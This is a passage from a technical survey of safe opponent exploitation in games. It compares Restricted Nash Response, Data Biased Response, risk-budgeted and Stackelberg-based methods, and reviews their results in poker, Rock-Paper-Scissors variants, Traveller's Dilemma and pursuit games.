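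To choose a restricted response, the agent still needs some idea of who its opponent is. CFR5 averaged 56 against the same eight opponents, a higher average than those of three of the seven restricted responses. Johanson and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive player, which chose among four stored responses according to how well each had done so far. They ran matches of 1,000 hands against two programs that none of the responses had been designed for. The adaptive player won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did when its stored responses were restricted, but did poorly against both programs when they were best responses.

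### Weights that depend on the evidence

Using a single weight assumes that every part of the prediction is equally reliable. In poker, an agent sees its opponent's first decision in every hand but may see a particular decision in the final betting round only a few times, or never. A weight of 0.9 might suit the first decision but be far too high where the prediction is just the default assumption that the opponent will call.

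Johanson and Bowling demonstrated this damage with an overly aggressive program, from which a perfectly informed agent could win 28 millibets per game in the simplified version. They modeled the program from a million observed games and computed restricted responses at a range of weights. As the weight rose, the responses won more against the model but much less against the program itself, because they were exploiting errors in the model.

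With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising the weight made the responses both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting the program. A million games of the program playing itself were useless as data, because the program avoided many situations that the responses would later lead it into. Games against the trivial player that never folds had forced it into those situations.

Johanson and Bowling's Data Biased Response gives each situation its own weight, which depends on the number of times n the agent has seen the opponent act there. They tried four rules, each with a maximum weight w_max:

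- **1-Step** uses w_max after a single observation.
- **10-Step** uses w_max after ten observations and 0 before that.
- **0–10 Linear** raises the weight in equal steps until it reaches w_max at ten observations.
- **s-Curve** uses w_max · n/(n + s), where s is a constant.

All four give the prediction a weight of 0 in situations that the agent has never observed. The agent prepares for the worst case there, so it needs no default assumption about how the opponent plays.

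The 1-Step rule still overfitted the model, so the default assumption was only part of the problem, and a frequency estimated from one or two observations is also unreliable. The other three rules did not overfit, even with w_max set to 1. With 100 or 1,000 observed games, the linear rule gained very little, but it became only marginally more exploitable as long as w_max was below 1. It also produced useful responses from the self-play games, though it did better with games against the trivial player.

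When w_max is 1, the s-Curve's weight equals the share of real observations the agent's records would contain if a hostile opponent had added s invented ones before the game started. After n real observations, that share is n/(n + s). Johanson and Bowling proved that the resulting strategy has the best worst-case payoff over all prior beliefs that count for no more than s observations in any situation.

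In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, suppose s is 10 and the observed frequencies stay at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The weight passes 5/9 at the 13th observation and reaches 5/6 at the 50th. The agent would play the even mix for the first 12 observations, the middle strategy through the 50th, and Paper alone after that.

If the model of the opponent is exactly right, no strategy, including Data Biased Response, can earn more against the opponent than a Restricted Nash Response with the same exploitability. Data Biased Response does better in practice because models built from observation are never exactly right.

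### How hostile an opponent to prepare for

Both methods assume that whenever the opponent departs from the prediction, it does so in the most damaging way. In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) call this "excessively conservative" when the agent is fairly confident in its model. They prefer to consider how the agent fares against opponents who play almost as predicted.

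They showed that a small error in the prediction can only do a little damage. If the opponent has N possible strategies, no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, and every predicted probability is off by less than d, then the agent's expected payoff changes by less than M · N · d. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, N is 3 and M is 1, so an agent that plays Paper and expects to earn 0.4 will still earn more than 0.25 on average if each predicted probability is off by less than 0.05.

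This is reassuring in a small game, but N counts complete strategies, each of which specifies an action for every situation that could arise. Poker has so many strategies that the bound is useless. The poker results also suggest that small errors in the prediction do more harm than one might expect. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program, since the same algorithm produced both and one ran for longer. Yet the best response to S1399 won only 75 millibets per hand from S1239, hardly more than the 70 that CFR5 won without any model. The restricted response to S1399 won 105. Preparing for a hostile opponent made the agent better at exploiting a harmless one, probably because it had to rely on weaknesses that the two programs shared.

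The bound also assumes that the opponent's strategy stays close to the prediction. Ganzfried and Sun point out that an opponent may play very cautiously at first, then turn aggressive once the agent starts to exploit this caution. They also note that Restricted Nash Response can use a weight as high as 0.95 or 0.99, so an agent with a good model need not be very conservative.

Wang and colleagues had already developed a method that prepares only for opponents who could plausibly have produced the data. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, the agent keeps every strategy π that satisfies

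Σ f(b) · ln( f(b)/π(b) ) ≤ [ (k − 1) · ln(N + 1) − ln δ ] / N,

where N is now the number of observations, k is the number of moves available to the opponent and f(b) is the observed frequency of move b. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from the observed frequencies. The agent then plays the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff against this set.

If the opponent draws its moves from a fixed distribution, the set contains that distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the agent's expected payoff is at least the safety value, because no opponent in the set is worse than the worst possible opponent. The right side shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the set narrows to the true distribution and the agent's strategy approaches the best response to it. Total regret over T games grows no faster than √(T ln T), so the average regret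 goes to zero.

This method can be more cautious than it sounds. With the same frequencies of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and δ at 0.05, the agent sticks to the even mix for the first 79 observations, because the set still includes an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, and no strategy can gain anything against that opponent. The agent can count on a profit only from the 80th observation.

A hostile opponent can also change strategy, so the agent regularly compares the opponent's recent moves with earlier ones and returns to its maximin strategy if the difference is statistically significant. The agent can still be exploited until the test detects the change. In one Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment, the opponent switched from mostly Rock to mostly Scissors after 1,000 rounds, and the agent's expected payoff dropped sharply before it recovered.

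Wang and colleagues applied the method to a table-tennis robot that must choose a forehand, middle or backhand stance before a person serves. They used 600 recorded serves to estimate how often each stance would return a ball served to each part of the table. The forehand stance returned 65% of balls served to the right but only 6% of those served to the left. The maximin strategy takes the middle stance 79% of the time and the forehand stance otherwise. It returns about 46% of balls served to either side and 70% of those served to the middle.

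Three volunteers each served more than 100 balls. The first spread them roughly evenly, and the robot soon learnt to stay in the middle. The second favoured the right, and the robot gradually moved to the forehand stance. The third deliberately changed sides after about 85 serves. The robot detected the change after 100 serves and returned to the maximin strategy. Its average expected success rate over the whole session was higher than with any fixed stance or with the same method without change detection. The robot's planning software calculated the expected success rates from the path of each ball.

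### The price of trusting a prediction

None of these methods avoids the basic trade-off, but we can work out how severe it has to be. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a strategy's payoff falls short of the best the agent could have had if it had known how the opponent would play. The largest such shortfall is called the missed opportunity when the prediction is right, and the risk when the prediction may be wrong. This risk is a stricter measure than loss relative to the safety value, because even a maximin player falls short of that best payoff.

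In one example, a version of matching pennies, the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent best-responds to its prediction with probability λ and otherwise plays heads and tails with equal probability. If it correctly predicts that the opponent will always show heads, it earns λ on average instead of 1, a missed opportunity of 1 − λ. If the opponent always shows tails instead, the agent loses λ on average when it could have won 1, so its risk is 1 + λ.

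No other strategy can do better. When the agent is sure of heads, it has to show heads with probability at least (1 + λ)/2 to fall short by at most 1 − λ if the prediction is right. It then falls short by at least 1 + λ if the prediction is wrong. The two shortfalls always add up to at least 2.

Li and colleagues extend this to any game in which the agent's safety value is 0 and no payoff is larger than α in absolute terms. The same mixture achieves

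missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ)α and risk ≤ (1 + λ)α,

and in some games no strategy can do better. They also studied games in which the players' moves change the situation they face next. There, the best limits they could prove match only up to a constant factor.

The bound describes the least favourable games, and Rock-Paper-Scissors is more favourable. There, an agent that plays the best strategy within a risk budget of 1/3 misses at most 1/3 when its prediction is right. Its payoff is never below −1/3, so it is never more than 4/3 short of the best possible payoff of 1. In matching pennies, an agent that misses at most 1/3 when its prediction is right has to accept that it could fall 5/3 short when the prediction is wrong. Matching pennies has no third move to hedge with, so an agent can do no better than the coin-flipping mixture that wasted half the possible gain in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

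### Checking the worst case before playing

The same prediction weight can be harmless with one model and lead to large losses with another, so an agent that sets only the weight does not know its worst case in advance. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 31, 2026) describes an agent that calculates the worst case of each new strategy before using it.

The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions, grouping similar situations. It gives each action's frequency a confidence interval that remains valid however often the agent checks it. If the whole interval lies more than 0.1 away from the equilibrium frequency, the agent treats the difference as real. It then models the opponent with the smallest deviation the interval allows and assumes equilibrium play everywhere else.

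Next, the agent computes a response to this model at one of seven weights between 0 and 0.9, applying the weight separately in each situation as Data Biased Response does. It then searches the entire game for the most damaging reply to this response. If the loss against that reply is within the risk budget, the agent can use the response. Otherwise it tries a lower weight. In matches of 800 hands, it repeats this process six times, considering at most two higher weights each time.

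If the model is wrong, the agent may gain nothing, but its expected loss in each hand stays within the budget, even against an opponent who knows its strategy. Like Guo's limit, the budget applies to each hand separately, so a budget of 0.15 chips permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands.

Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. It faced 12 opponents who made one or two isolated blunders and 12 who deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. The table shows the average expected gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

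| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited (of 24) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Equilibrium until tests show a profit, then best response | 0.034 | 11 | not calculated |
| Coin flip between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Certified response | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

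Li and Huang emphasise that their agent gained 6.2 times as much as the method that waits for proof of a profit, but that method gained almost nothing. The comparison with a fixed weight of 0.5 is more informative. The fixed weight gained nearly as much as the agent and stayed within the budget, though nothing guaranteed that it would. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed weight of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. The main benefit of the calculation is that the agent does not have to guess which weights are safe.

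Their results also bear on Ganzfried and Sun's objection. In a separate test with exact models, the best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable, and could lose 3.01 chips per hand. When an opponent is close to equilibrium, many of the agent's choices are nearly tied. A best response always takes whichever option is slightly ahead, which produces an extreme strategy that a hostile opponent can punish heavily.

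To check the guarantee, Li and Huang tested the agent against three adaptive opponents. One of them played badly at first to tempt the agent into exploiting it, then switched to the most damaging reply. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 when it played without a budget. Across Leduc hold'em, a larger version of it and Liar's Dice, the agent did not exceed the limit by more than the solver's margin of error in any of the 36,000 hands.

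The agent is much slower to find opportunities than to rule out dangers. To identify an opponent who takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, it needs about 1,000 observations of that kind of situation, but 800 hands provide only a few dozen. With a more sensitive version of the test, the agent found something to exploit in one of the 12 slightly deviating opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, it gained only 0.008 chips per hand.

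The method also needs a game small enough to search completely. In Leduc, the worst-case calculation takes about 3 milliseconds, while computing the response takes 6.6 seconds. In full-size poker, neither calculation would be exact.

### Hostile with some probability, rational otherwise

An agent with no prediction can still weigh two assumptions about its opponent. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried assumes that the opponent minimises the agent's payoff with some probability h and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's strategy. The agent plays a best response to that mixture. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game for every h. Finding one when h is below 1 is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general algorithm is known. An agent that has a prediction can use it in place of the hostile part of the mixture, which extends Restricted Nash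 Response to games that are not zero-sum.

In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, driving straight is worthwhile only if the opponent goes straight less than 10% of the time. A hostile opponent always goes straight. If h is above 0.1, the agent should therefore always swerve, which is its maximin strategy. If h is below 0.1, swerving 90% of the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, is also a safe equilibrium strategy. So is never swerving, because a rational opponent then swerves and a hostile one appears too rarely to make swerving the better choice. A safe equilibrium can therefore have a worst-case payoff of −10, the lowest in the game.

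In Ganzfried's second example, a defender chooses which of three targets to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack. The defender can use its Nash strategy for h up to 0.314 and its maximin strategy for h from 0.569 upwards. Between those values, it plays a third strategy. The worst-case payoffs, calculated from the payoffs he gives, are about −3.06 for the Nash strategy, −1.77 for the third strategy and −0.96 for the maximin strategy.

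## Responding to a prediction when interests partly agree

Safe Policy Selection and Restricted Nash Response both guard against an opponent who tries to hurt the agent. In a zero-sum game, any opponent who plays well does this. Damer and Gini found problems with both methods in games where the players share some interests.

### Where the zero-sum methods fall short

A risk budget limits how far the agent's worst-case payoff can fall below the safety value, so it helps only if the safety value is high enough to be worth guaranteeing. Suppose the opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors has a fourth move, Punish, which gives both players −2 whatever the agent plays, so the safety value drops from 0 to −2. No strategy can earn less than −2, so every strategy satisfies even a budget of 0. Safe Policy Selection then plays a full best response to its prediction in every round.

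An opponent who can work out the agent's predictions will win every round without ever using Punish. The agent scores −1 for each loss, a point above the safety value, so its budget grows as it loses. The guarantee still holds, but it is only for an average of −2. The even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors would have earned 0 against any opponent unwilling to give up 2 points to punish. Damer and Gini do not use Safe Policy Selection in games with a punishing move.

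Restricted Nash Response has a different weakness outside zero-sum games. The agent uses a Nash equilibrium of the modified game, in which the free opponent pursues its own payoffs. There may be several equilibria, so the agent needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the one with the highest payoff. (Damer and Gini proved that in zero-sum games the modified game never has two distinct equilibria.) Even with a single equilibrium, a higher prediction weight can make the agent do worse against the opponent it predicts.

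This happens in Rock/Spock/Paper/Lizard/Scissors, the five-move game introduced earlier. The table shows the Restricted Nash Response when the agent predicts Rock with certainty.

| Prediction weight | Agent's strategy | Payoff if the opponent plays Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Each move with probability 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Spock 0.4, Lizard 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Above 0.4 | Spock | 1.5 |

In the modified game, the opponent plays the predicted Rock with probability w and chooses freely the rest of the time. The even mix stays in equilibrium only if the opponent plays each move one fifth of the time overall, so the opponent must play Rock less often when choosing freely. When w reaches 0.2, the predicted Rock already accounts for the full fifth, and above 0.2 the even mix is no longer in equilibrium.

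In the new equilibrium, the free opponent mixes Paper and Scissors, and the agent has to play Lizard 60% of the time to keep the opponent indifferent between those two moves. Lizard loses 1.5 to Rock, so an agent that grows more confident in its prediction and raises the prediction's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 goes from breaking even against Rock to losing 0.3 a round.

### Treating the opponent as a follower

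Damer and Gini's solution uses an idea that Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced to study competing firms. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a mixed strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses a best response. The leader can gain from committing even though the follower has more information.

Kroer's *Lecture Note 16* (2022) gives the example of an inspector and a player who may cheat. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting when there is no cheating, 6 when an inspection catches cheating, and 10 when the player cheats and nobody inspects. The player gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 9 if caught. In the only Nash equilibrium, the inspector inspects 10% of the time, the player cheats 20% of the time, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2. But if the inspector commits to inspecting 10% of the time and the player responds by not cheating, the inspector's expected payoff is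 −0.1.

Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, or RSRS, treats the agent as a leader. The agent assumes that the opponent will follow the prediction with probability w and will otherwise play a best response to the agent's strategy. It chooses the strategy s₁ that maximises

w · U₁(s₁, p₂) + (1 − w) · U₁(s₁, b(s₁)),

where p₂ is the prediction and b(s₁) is the opponent's best response to s₁. The strategy must also satisfy a risk budget r:

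U₁(s₁, m₂) ≥ V₁ − r for every opponent move m₂.

The method without the budget is called Restricted Stackelberg Response (RSR). In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is also the most damaging one, so RSR has the same objective as Restricted Nash Response.

No player in the repeated game is really a leader, but Damer and Gini describe treating the agent as one as a convenient way to handle an opponent who can anticipate the agent's strategy. This assumption also gives a sensible result in the Punish example. A best-responding opponent would never give up 2 points to punish, so an agent with no confidence in its prediction plays the even mix and earns 0, even though the budget permits every strategy.

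### Computing the response

The objective is awkward to maximise directly because the opponent's best response changes with the agent's strategy. Damer and Gini adapt a standard method for finding the best strategy to commit to. Conitzer and Korzhyk explain in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011) that the leader can assume the follower will play a single move, so the leader can consider each of the follower's moves in turn and find the best strategy that makes the follower willing to play it.

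For each opponent move m, the agent solves a linear program that maximises

w · U₁(s₁, p₂) + (1 − w) · U₁(s₁, m)

over its own mixed strategies, subject to

U₂(s₁, m) ≥ U₂(s₁, m₂) and U₁(s₁, m₂) ≥ V₁ − r for every opponent move m₂.

The first constraint makes m a best response, and the second enforces the risk budget. A program has no solution if no strategy within the budget makes m a best response. At least one program always has a solution, because a maximin strategy satisfies any budget and the opponent has a best response to it. The agent plays the solution with the highest value. Computation time grows only polynomially with the number of moves.

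To write down the first constraint, the agent has to know the opponent's payoffs. Safe Policy Selection needs only the agent's own.

The risk budget r limits which strategies the agent can play, and the prediction weight w only affects its choice among them. In the five-move game, for example, a budget of 0 leaves only the even mix. The agent can therefore set r each round by the rule used in Safe Policy Selection and keep the same guarantee, however badly it chooses w.

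Damer considered a version in which the weight would take priority. It applies the budget to the payoffs of the modified game, which already assume that the prediction is right with probability w. Suppose the agent predicts Rock with a weight of 0.9 and considers playing Spock. If the free opponent replies with Lizard, the payoff in the modified game is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2. Spock would therefore be allowed even with a budget of 0, although the agent would actually lose 1.5 against Lizard. Damer rejected this version because it would lose the guarantee.

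### The five-move game

Damer and Gini demonstrate the method by predicting with certainty that the opponent will play Rock and setting a budget of 1.5. The safety value is 0 and the lowest payoff is −1.5, so this budget allows every strategy, and RSRS gives the same result as RSR. The agent plays Spock with probability 0.6 and Scissors with probability 0.4 when w is below 0.6, and plays only Spock when w is above 0.6.

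The table gives the payoffs for each opponent reply, with the agent's payoff first.

| Opponent plays | Against Spock | Against Scissors | Against the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Spock | 0, 0 | −1.5, 0.5 | −0.6, 0.2 |
| Paper | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −1.5 | −0.1, 0.3 |
| Lizard | −1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.3, 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 | 0.3, −0.9 |

The agent wants the opponent to play Rock, because Spock then earns 1.5. But an opponent who expects Spock will play Paper. The agent can make Rock more attractive to the opponent, and Paper less so, by sometimes playing Scissors. If the agent plays Spock with probability x and Scissors otherwise, the opponent's payoff is 1.5 − 2x from Rock and 3x − 1.5 from Paper. Rock is at least as good for the opponent as Paper when x is at most 0.6. The agent earns 2x − 0.5 against Rock, so it sets x to 0.6 and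 expects to earn 0.7.

Both players do better than in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each has an expected payoff of 0. The mix cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium in which the opponent plays Rock, because the agent would do better by dropping Scissors. Restricted Nash Response therefore cannot use the mix to keep the opponent playing Rock, but RSR can because it accounts for the opponent's switch to Paper if the agent dropped Scissors.

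The switch at 0.6 follows from comparing the two strategies. The mix is worth 0.7 at every weight, because the predicted move and the opponent's best response are both Rock. Pure Spock is worth 1.5 if the prediction is right and −0.5 against a best-responding opponent, which makes its value

1.5w − 0.5(1 − w) = 2w − 0.5.

This equals 0.7 when w is 0.6.

At the switch, the agent gives up 1.2 against a best-responding opponent to gain 0.8 against the prediction. The gain is two thirds of the loss, which is also the ratio of 0.4 to 0.6. Damer and Gini proved that this holds in every game. Whenever a small increase in w makes the agent jump from one strategy to another with r held fixed,

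(gain if the prediction is right) / (loss against a best-responding opponent) = (1 − w)/w.

The two strategies have the same value at the weight w where the agent switches. At that point, w times the extra payoff from the predicted behaviour equals (1 − w) times the payoff lost to the best-responding opponent. Rearranging gives the ratio.

Damer and Gini also proved that each jump to a higher weight improves the payoff against the prediction and lowers it against a best-responding opponent. Restricted Nash Response does not have this property outside zero-sum games, as the five-move game showed.

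The same theorem also applies when the budget restricts the agent. The table shows the switch, calculated from the game's payoffs, for three budgets. Below the switch, the agent plays the mix of 0.6 Spock and 0.4 Scissors under all three, because the mix's worst-case payoff is −0.6, which even the smallest budget allows.

| Risk budget | Strategy above the switch | Payoff if the prediction is right | Payoff against a best-responding opponent | Weight at the switch |
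|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Spock 0.7, Scissors 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | Spock 5/6, Scissors 1/6 | 1.17 | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

With a small budget, the agent needs more confidence in its prediction before it abandons the mix. Even a slightly higher probability of Spock makes the opponent prefer Paper, so the agent immediately loses the opponent's cooperation but can gain little from a correct prediction.

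### When the opponent is indifferent

The figure of 0.7 depends on what the opponent does when two moves are equally good for it. Against the mix, Rock and Paper both give the opponent 0.3, but the agent gets 0.7 if the opponent plays Rock and −0.1 if it plays Paper. Damer and Gini assume that the opponent will choose Rock. This is the usual convention for Stackelberg games, but an indifferent opponent has no reason to follow it.

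The agent can avoid the problem by playing Spock slightly less often. If it plays Spock with probability 0.59 and Scissors with probability 0.41, the opponent gets 0.32 from Rock and 0.27 from Paper. Rock is then strictly better for the opponent, and the agent still earns 0.68. An agent using this mix should switch to pure Spock at a weight of w = 0.59, where 2w − 0.5 equals 0.68.

Software that assumed the opponent would break ties against the agent could not find a best strategy. The agent can improve on any probability of Spock below 0.6 by moving a little closer to 0.6, but at 0.6 itself the payoff drops to −0.1. Kroer points out the same difficulty for the inspector, who would have to inspect slightly more than 10% of the time.

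This weakness is common. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) showed in *Pure or Unstable* that when a game's payoffs are drawn at random from continuous distributions, the best strategy to commit to is, with probability 1, either a single move to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixed strategy to which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. The five-move game is too symmetrical for their theorem to apply directly, but its mix has the same weakness. They also cite a result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that in almost all games a leader can get as close as it likes to the ideal payoff without relying on favourable ties.

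How close the agent should go to the point where the opponent is indifferent between Rock and Paper depends on how accurately the opponent judges its payoffs. If the agent plays Spock with probability 0.59, an opponent who misjudges its payoffs by more than 0.05 may still play Paper. Each further 0.01 reduction in that probability lowers the agent's payoff by 0.02 and increases the opponent's preference for Rock over Paper by 0.05. To allow for errors of up to 0.1, the agent can play Spock with probability 0.58 and earn 0.66.

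Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) turned this precaution into a general method in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any move whose payoff is within δ of its best, and prepares for the one that hurts the leader most. If the game meets a mild condition and δ is small, the leader's payoff falls short of the ideal by at most an amount proportional to δ. The robust strategy is much harder to compute than an ordinary commitment, which takes one linear program for each follower move. Gan and colleagues proved that no efficient method can approximate the robust solution arbitrarily closely unless P = NP.

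### Learning the prediction weight

The agent still has to choose the prediction weight w. Damer and Gini estimate it from the opponent's past moves by comparing the hypothesis that the opponent follows the prediction with the hypothesis that it responds to the agent's strategy. The two hypotheses start with equal probability. After each round, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the opponent's actual move under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new w is the probability that the opponent follows the prediction.

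The first explanation is easy to score because the prediction already assigns a probability to every move, but the second is harder. If it required a perfect best response every time, a single imperfect move would reduce its probability to 0 and leave the agent with a weight of 1 for the rest of the match. Damer and Gini note that an opponent could get around such a test by always playing the second-best reply. In the five-move game, the opponent's second-best reply to Spock is Lizard, which does the agent the most damage.

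They therefore assume that the opponent usually, but not always, prefers moves with higher payoffs. The probability of a move m is

P(m) = exp(λ · U₂(s₁, m)) / Σ exp(λ · U₂(s₁, m₂)),

where the sum runs over all the opponent's moves. Economists call this a quantal response model. When λ is 0, the opponent chooses at random. As λ rises, it concentrates on its best responses.

After every round, the agent finds the λ that makes all the opponent's past moves most likely. If those moves have all been best responses, a larger λ always fits better, so the algorithm keeps the estimate finite by starting with one invented round. In it, the opponent chose a move worth 0.9 when the other two were worth 0 and 1. On its own, this round gives a λ of ln 9, or about 2.2. An opponent with that λ who faces pure Spock would play Paper 86% of the time, Lizard 10%, Spock 3% and Rock 1%.

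Suppose the agent predicts Rock with probability 0.6 and the other moves with probability 0.1 each, and its weight has reached 0.9. With this less certain prediction and a budget of 1.5, the switch comes at a weight of 0.75, so the agent plays pure Spock. The opponent replies with Paper. If λ stays at 2.2 for simplicity, the new weight is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.86) ≈ 0.51.

The agent returns to its mixed strategy after the opponent plays Paper just once. If the opponent had played Rock instead, the weight would have risen to 0.998.

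The model also detects the opponent who always answers Spock with Lizard. After a long run of Lizards, the fitted λ falls to about 0.5, and the model assigns Lizard a probability of 0.23. Each further Lizard lowers the weight as long as the prediction assigns Lizard a probability of only 0.1.

Damer and Gini prove no performance guarantee for this procedure and leave the question to future work. The risk budget limits how much the agent can lose from a bad weight. But in a game with a punishing move, the budget rules nothing out, so the weight is the agent's only protection. Li and Huang's agent checks the worst case before it accepts a weight, so they can offer a guarantee for each hand, but only relative to the most hostile opponent.

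The comparison also leaves out opponents who neither follow the prediction nor simply pursue their own payoffs. Damer and Gini give the example of a mildly hostile opponent, who will hold RSRS to the safety value. They suggest the agent might do better by offering this opponent a stronger incentive to cooperate.

In the five-move game, suppose the opponent values each point the agent loses as much as a tenth of a point of its own. If the agent plays Spock with probability 0.59 and Scissors with probability 0.41, this opponent prefers Paper, which earns it 0.05 less than Rock but reduces the agent's payoff from 0.68 to −0.09. If the agent lowers the probability of Spock to 0.58, Rock becomes the opponent's best choice again, and the agent earns 0.66.

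## How the algorithms compare

Damer and Gini compared RSRS with five other ways to play: a plain best response to the prediction, Safe Policy Selection, Restricted Nash Response, RSR and the learning algorithm GIGA-WoLF. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and they averaged the results over 100 matches. RSRS set its risk budget by the rule from Safe Policy Selection, while RSR had no budget. RSRS, RSR and Restricted Nash Response used the same method to learn the prediction weight from the opponent's moves.

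Every method except GIGA-WoLF predicted the opponent by fictitious play, with each move's count starting at one. Damer calls this prediction algorithm "deliberately poor". RSRS is meant to do well when the prediction is wrong, so a good predictor would have made the test easier.

GIGA-WoLF makes no prediction. After each round it shifts its mixed strategy towards moves with higher payoffs, and it learns faster when it is losing than when it is winning. Bowling (2005) proved in *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning* that it is a no-regret algorithm like Hedge, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as any single move would have done against the opponent's actual moves. Damer and Gini add that it is certain to reach an equilibrium when it plays a copy of itself. But Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) point out in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning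 in multi-agent systems* that the equilibrium proof covers only games with two players and two moves each.

### Results in three games

The first game was Rock/Spock/Paper/Lizard/Scissors, the five-move game introduced earlier. In the second, Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a whole number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number in points. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains an extra point and the other loses one.

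The third was a game of pursuit and evasion with four locations. Each player receives the value of the location it chooses. The pursuer gets another 10 if both choose the same location, and the evader gets another 10 if they don't. Damer and Gini say only that the values run from 0 to 4, but the equilibrium they report implies values of 0, 1, 2 and 4.

In all three games, the methods faced a best-responding opponent and a worst-case opponent. In the five-move game they also faced a simple learner, which observed the agent for 50 rounds and then played a best response to what it had seen.

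| Game | Opponent | Most successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-move game | Best-responding | RSR and RSRS | GIGA-WoLF beats the safety value, Safe Policy Selection only reaches it, and Restricted Nash Response does worse than RSR |
| Five-move game | Worst-case | Safe Policy Selection and RSRS, which soon play the maximin strategy | GIGA-WoLF approaches the safety value; Restricted Nash Response does better than RSR |
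| Five-move game | Switches after round 50 | GIGA-WoLF, which adapts fastest | The methods that use a prediction |
| Traveller's Dilemma | Best-responding | RSR and RSRS | Restricted Nash Response soon plays 1; the other three get there gradually |
| Traveller's Dilemma | Worst-case | All but RSR eventually play 1, the maximin strategy | RSR |
| Pursuit, agent evades | Best-responding | None named | Plain best response does very badly |
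| Pursuit, agent evades | Worst-case | Safe Policy Selection and RSRS | Plain best response does very badly |
| Pursuit, agent pursues | Best-responding | RSR and RSRS | The other four |
| Pursuit, agent pursues | Worst-case | Safe Policy Selection and RSRS | The other four never find the maximin strategy |

In the five-move game, a plain best response plays a single move, and any single move earns −0.5 per round against a best-responding opponent and −1.5 against a worst-case one, or −50 and −150 over 100 rounds. Safe Policy Selection and RSRS could fall at most 5.2 points short of the safety value over the whole match, because Damer and Gini used an allowance of 1/t in round t.

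RSR and RSRS needed 10 to 20 rounds, up to a fifth of the match, to recognise a best-responding opponent, and then exploited its self-interest. Safe Policy Selection treated the same opponent as hostile and earned about 0. Restricted Nash Response used the same prediction weights as RSR but earned less, because its strategy has to be a best response to the opponent's. Against the worst-case opponent, Restricted Nash Response earned more than RSR, because RSR relies more on the opponent's self-interest.

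The methods that use a prediction did poorly against the opponent that switched after round 50. By then, the agent had built up a large budget and was almost certain that its opponent was not best-responding, so its strategy changed only when its tally changed.

In the pursuit game, RSRS took longer than Safe Policy Selection to settle on the maximin strategy against a worst-case opponent. Damer and Gini explain that this happened because RSRS did better in the early rounds and so used up its budget more slowly. The update rule supports this explanation, since if two agents have received the same allowances, the one with more budget left has lost less.

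### Checking the results

Damer and Gini published these results as curves, without tables of payoffs, so the exact differences are hard to determine. The games are simple enough to calculate what a successful commitment should earn, though, and the answer often depends on which move the opponent chooses when two are equally good for it.

Suppose the agent commits to 10 in Traveller's Dilemma. The opponent gets 10 whether it matches or names 9, since naming 9 earns it 9 plus a bonus of 1. The agent gets 10 if the opponent matches but only 8 if it names 9. RSR assumes the opponent will match.

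The reported curves suggest that the simulated opponent sometimes undercut. If it had always matched, the plain best responder would have stayed at 8 or 9, but Damer and Gini report that it slid towards 1. Even so, an agent that commits to 10 and is always undercut earns 8, far more than the 1 it would get if both players named 1. If it instead names 9 in 90% of rounds and 10 in the rest, the opponent's only best response is 9, and the agent earns 8.9 on average. RSR and RSRS can therefore do well without the opponent breaking ties in their favour, although they need it to do so to earn 10.

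The result for Restricted Nash Response in this game is less reliable. Damer and Gini describe both players naming 1 as the equilibrium, but with a bonus of 1, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium, because undercutting by one never gives a higher payoff than matching. The quick drop to 1 may come from how the software chose among equilibria or broke ties. With a larger bonus, undercutting by one would be strictly better than matching, so both players naming 1 would be the only equilibrium.

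Ties matter more in the pursuit game, where each player's best commitment is its Nash strategy. The evader then chooses the most valuable location only 2.5% of the time. RSR assumes that the pursuer will search that location, but the pursuer is indifferent among all four. The table gives the agent's expected payoffs, calculated from the values 0, 1, 2 and 4.

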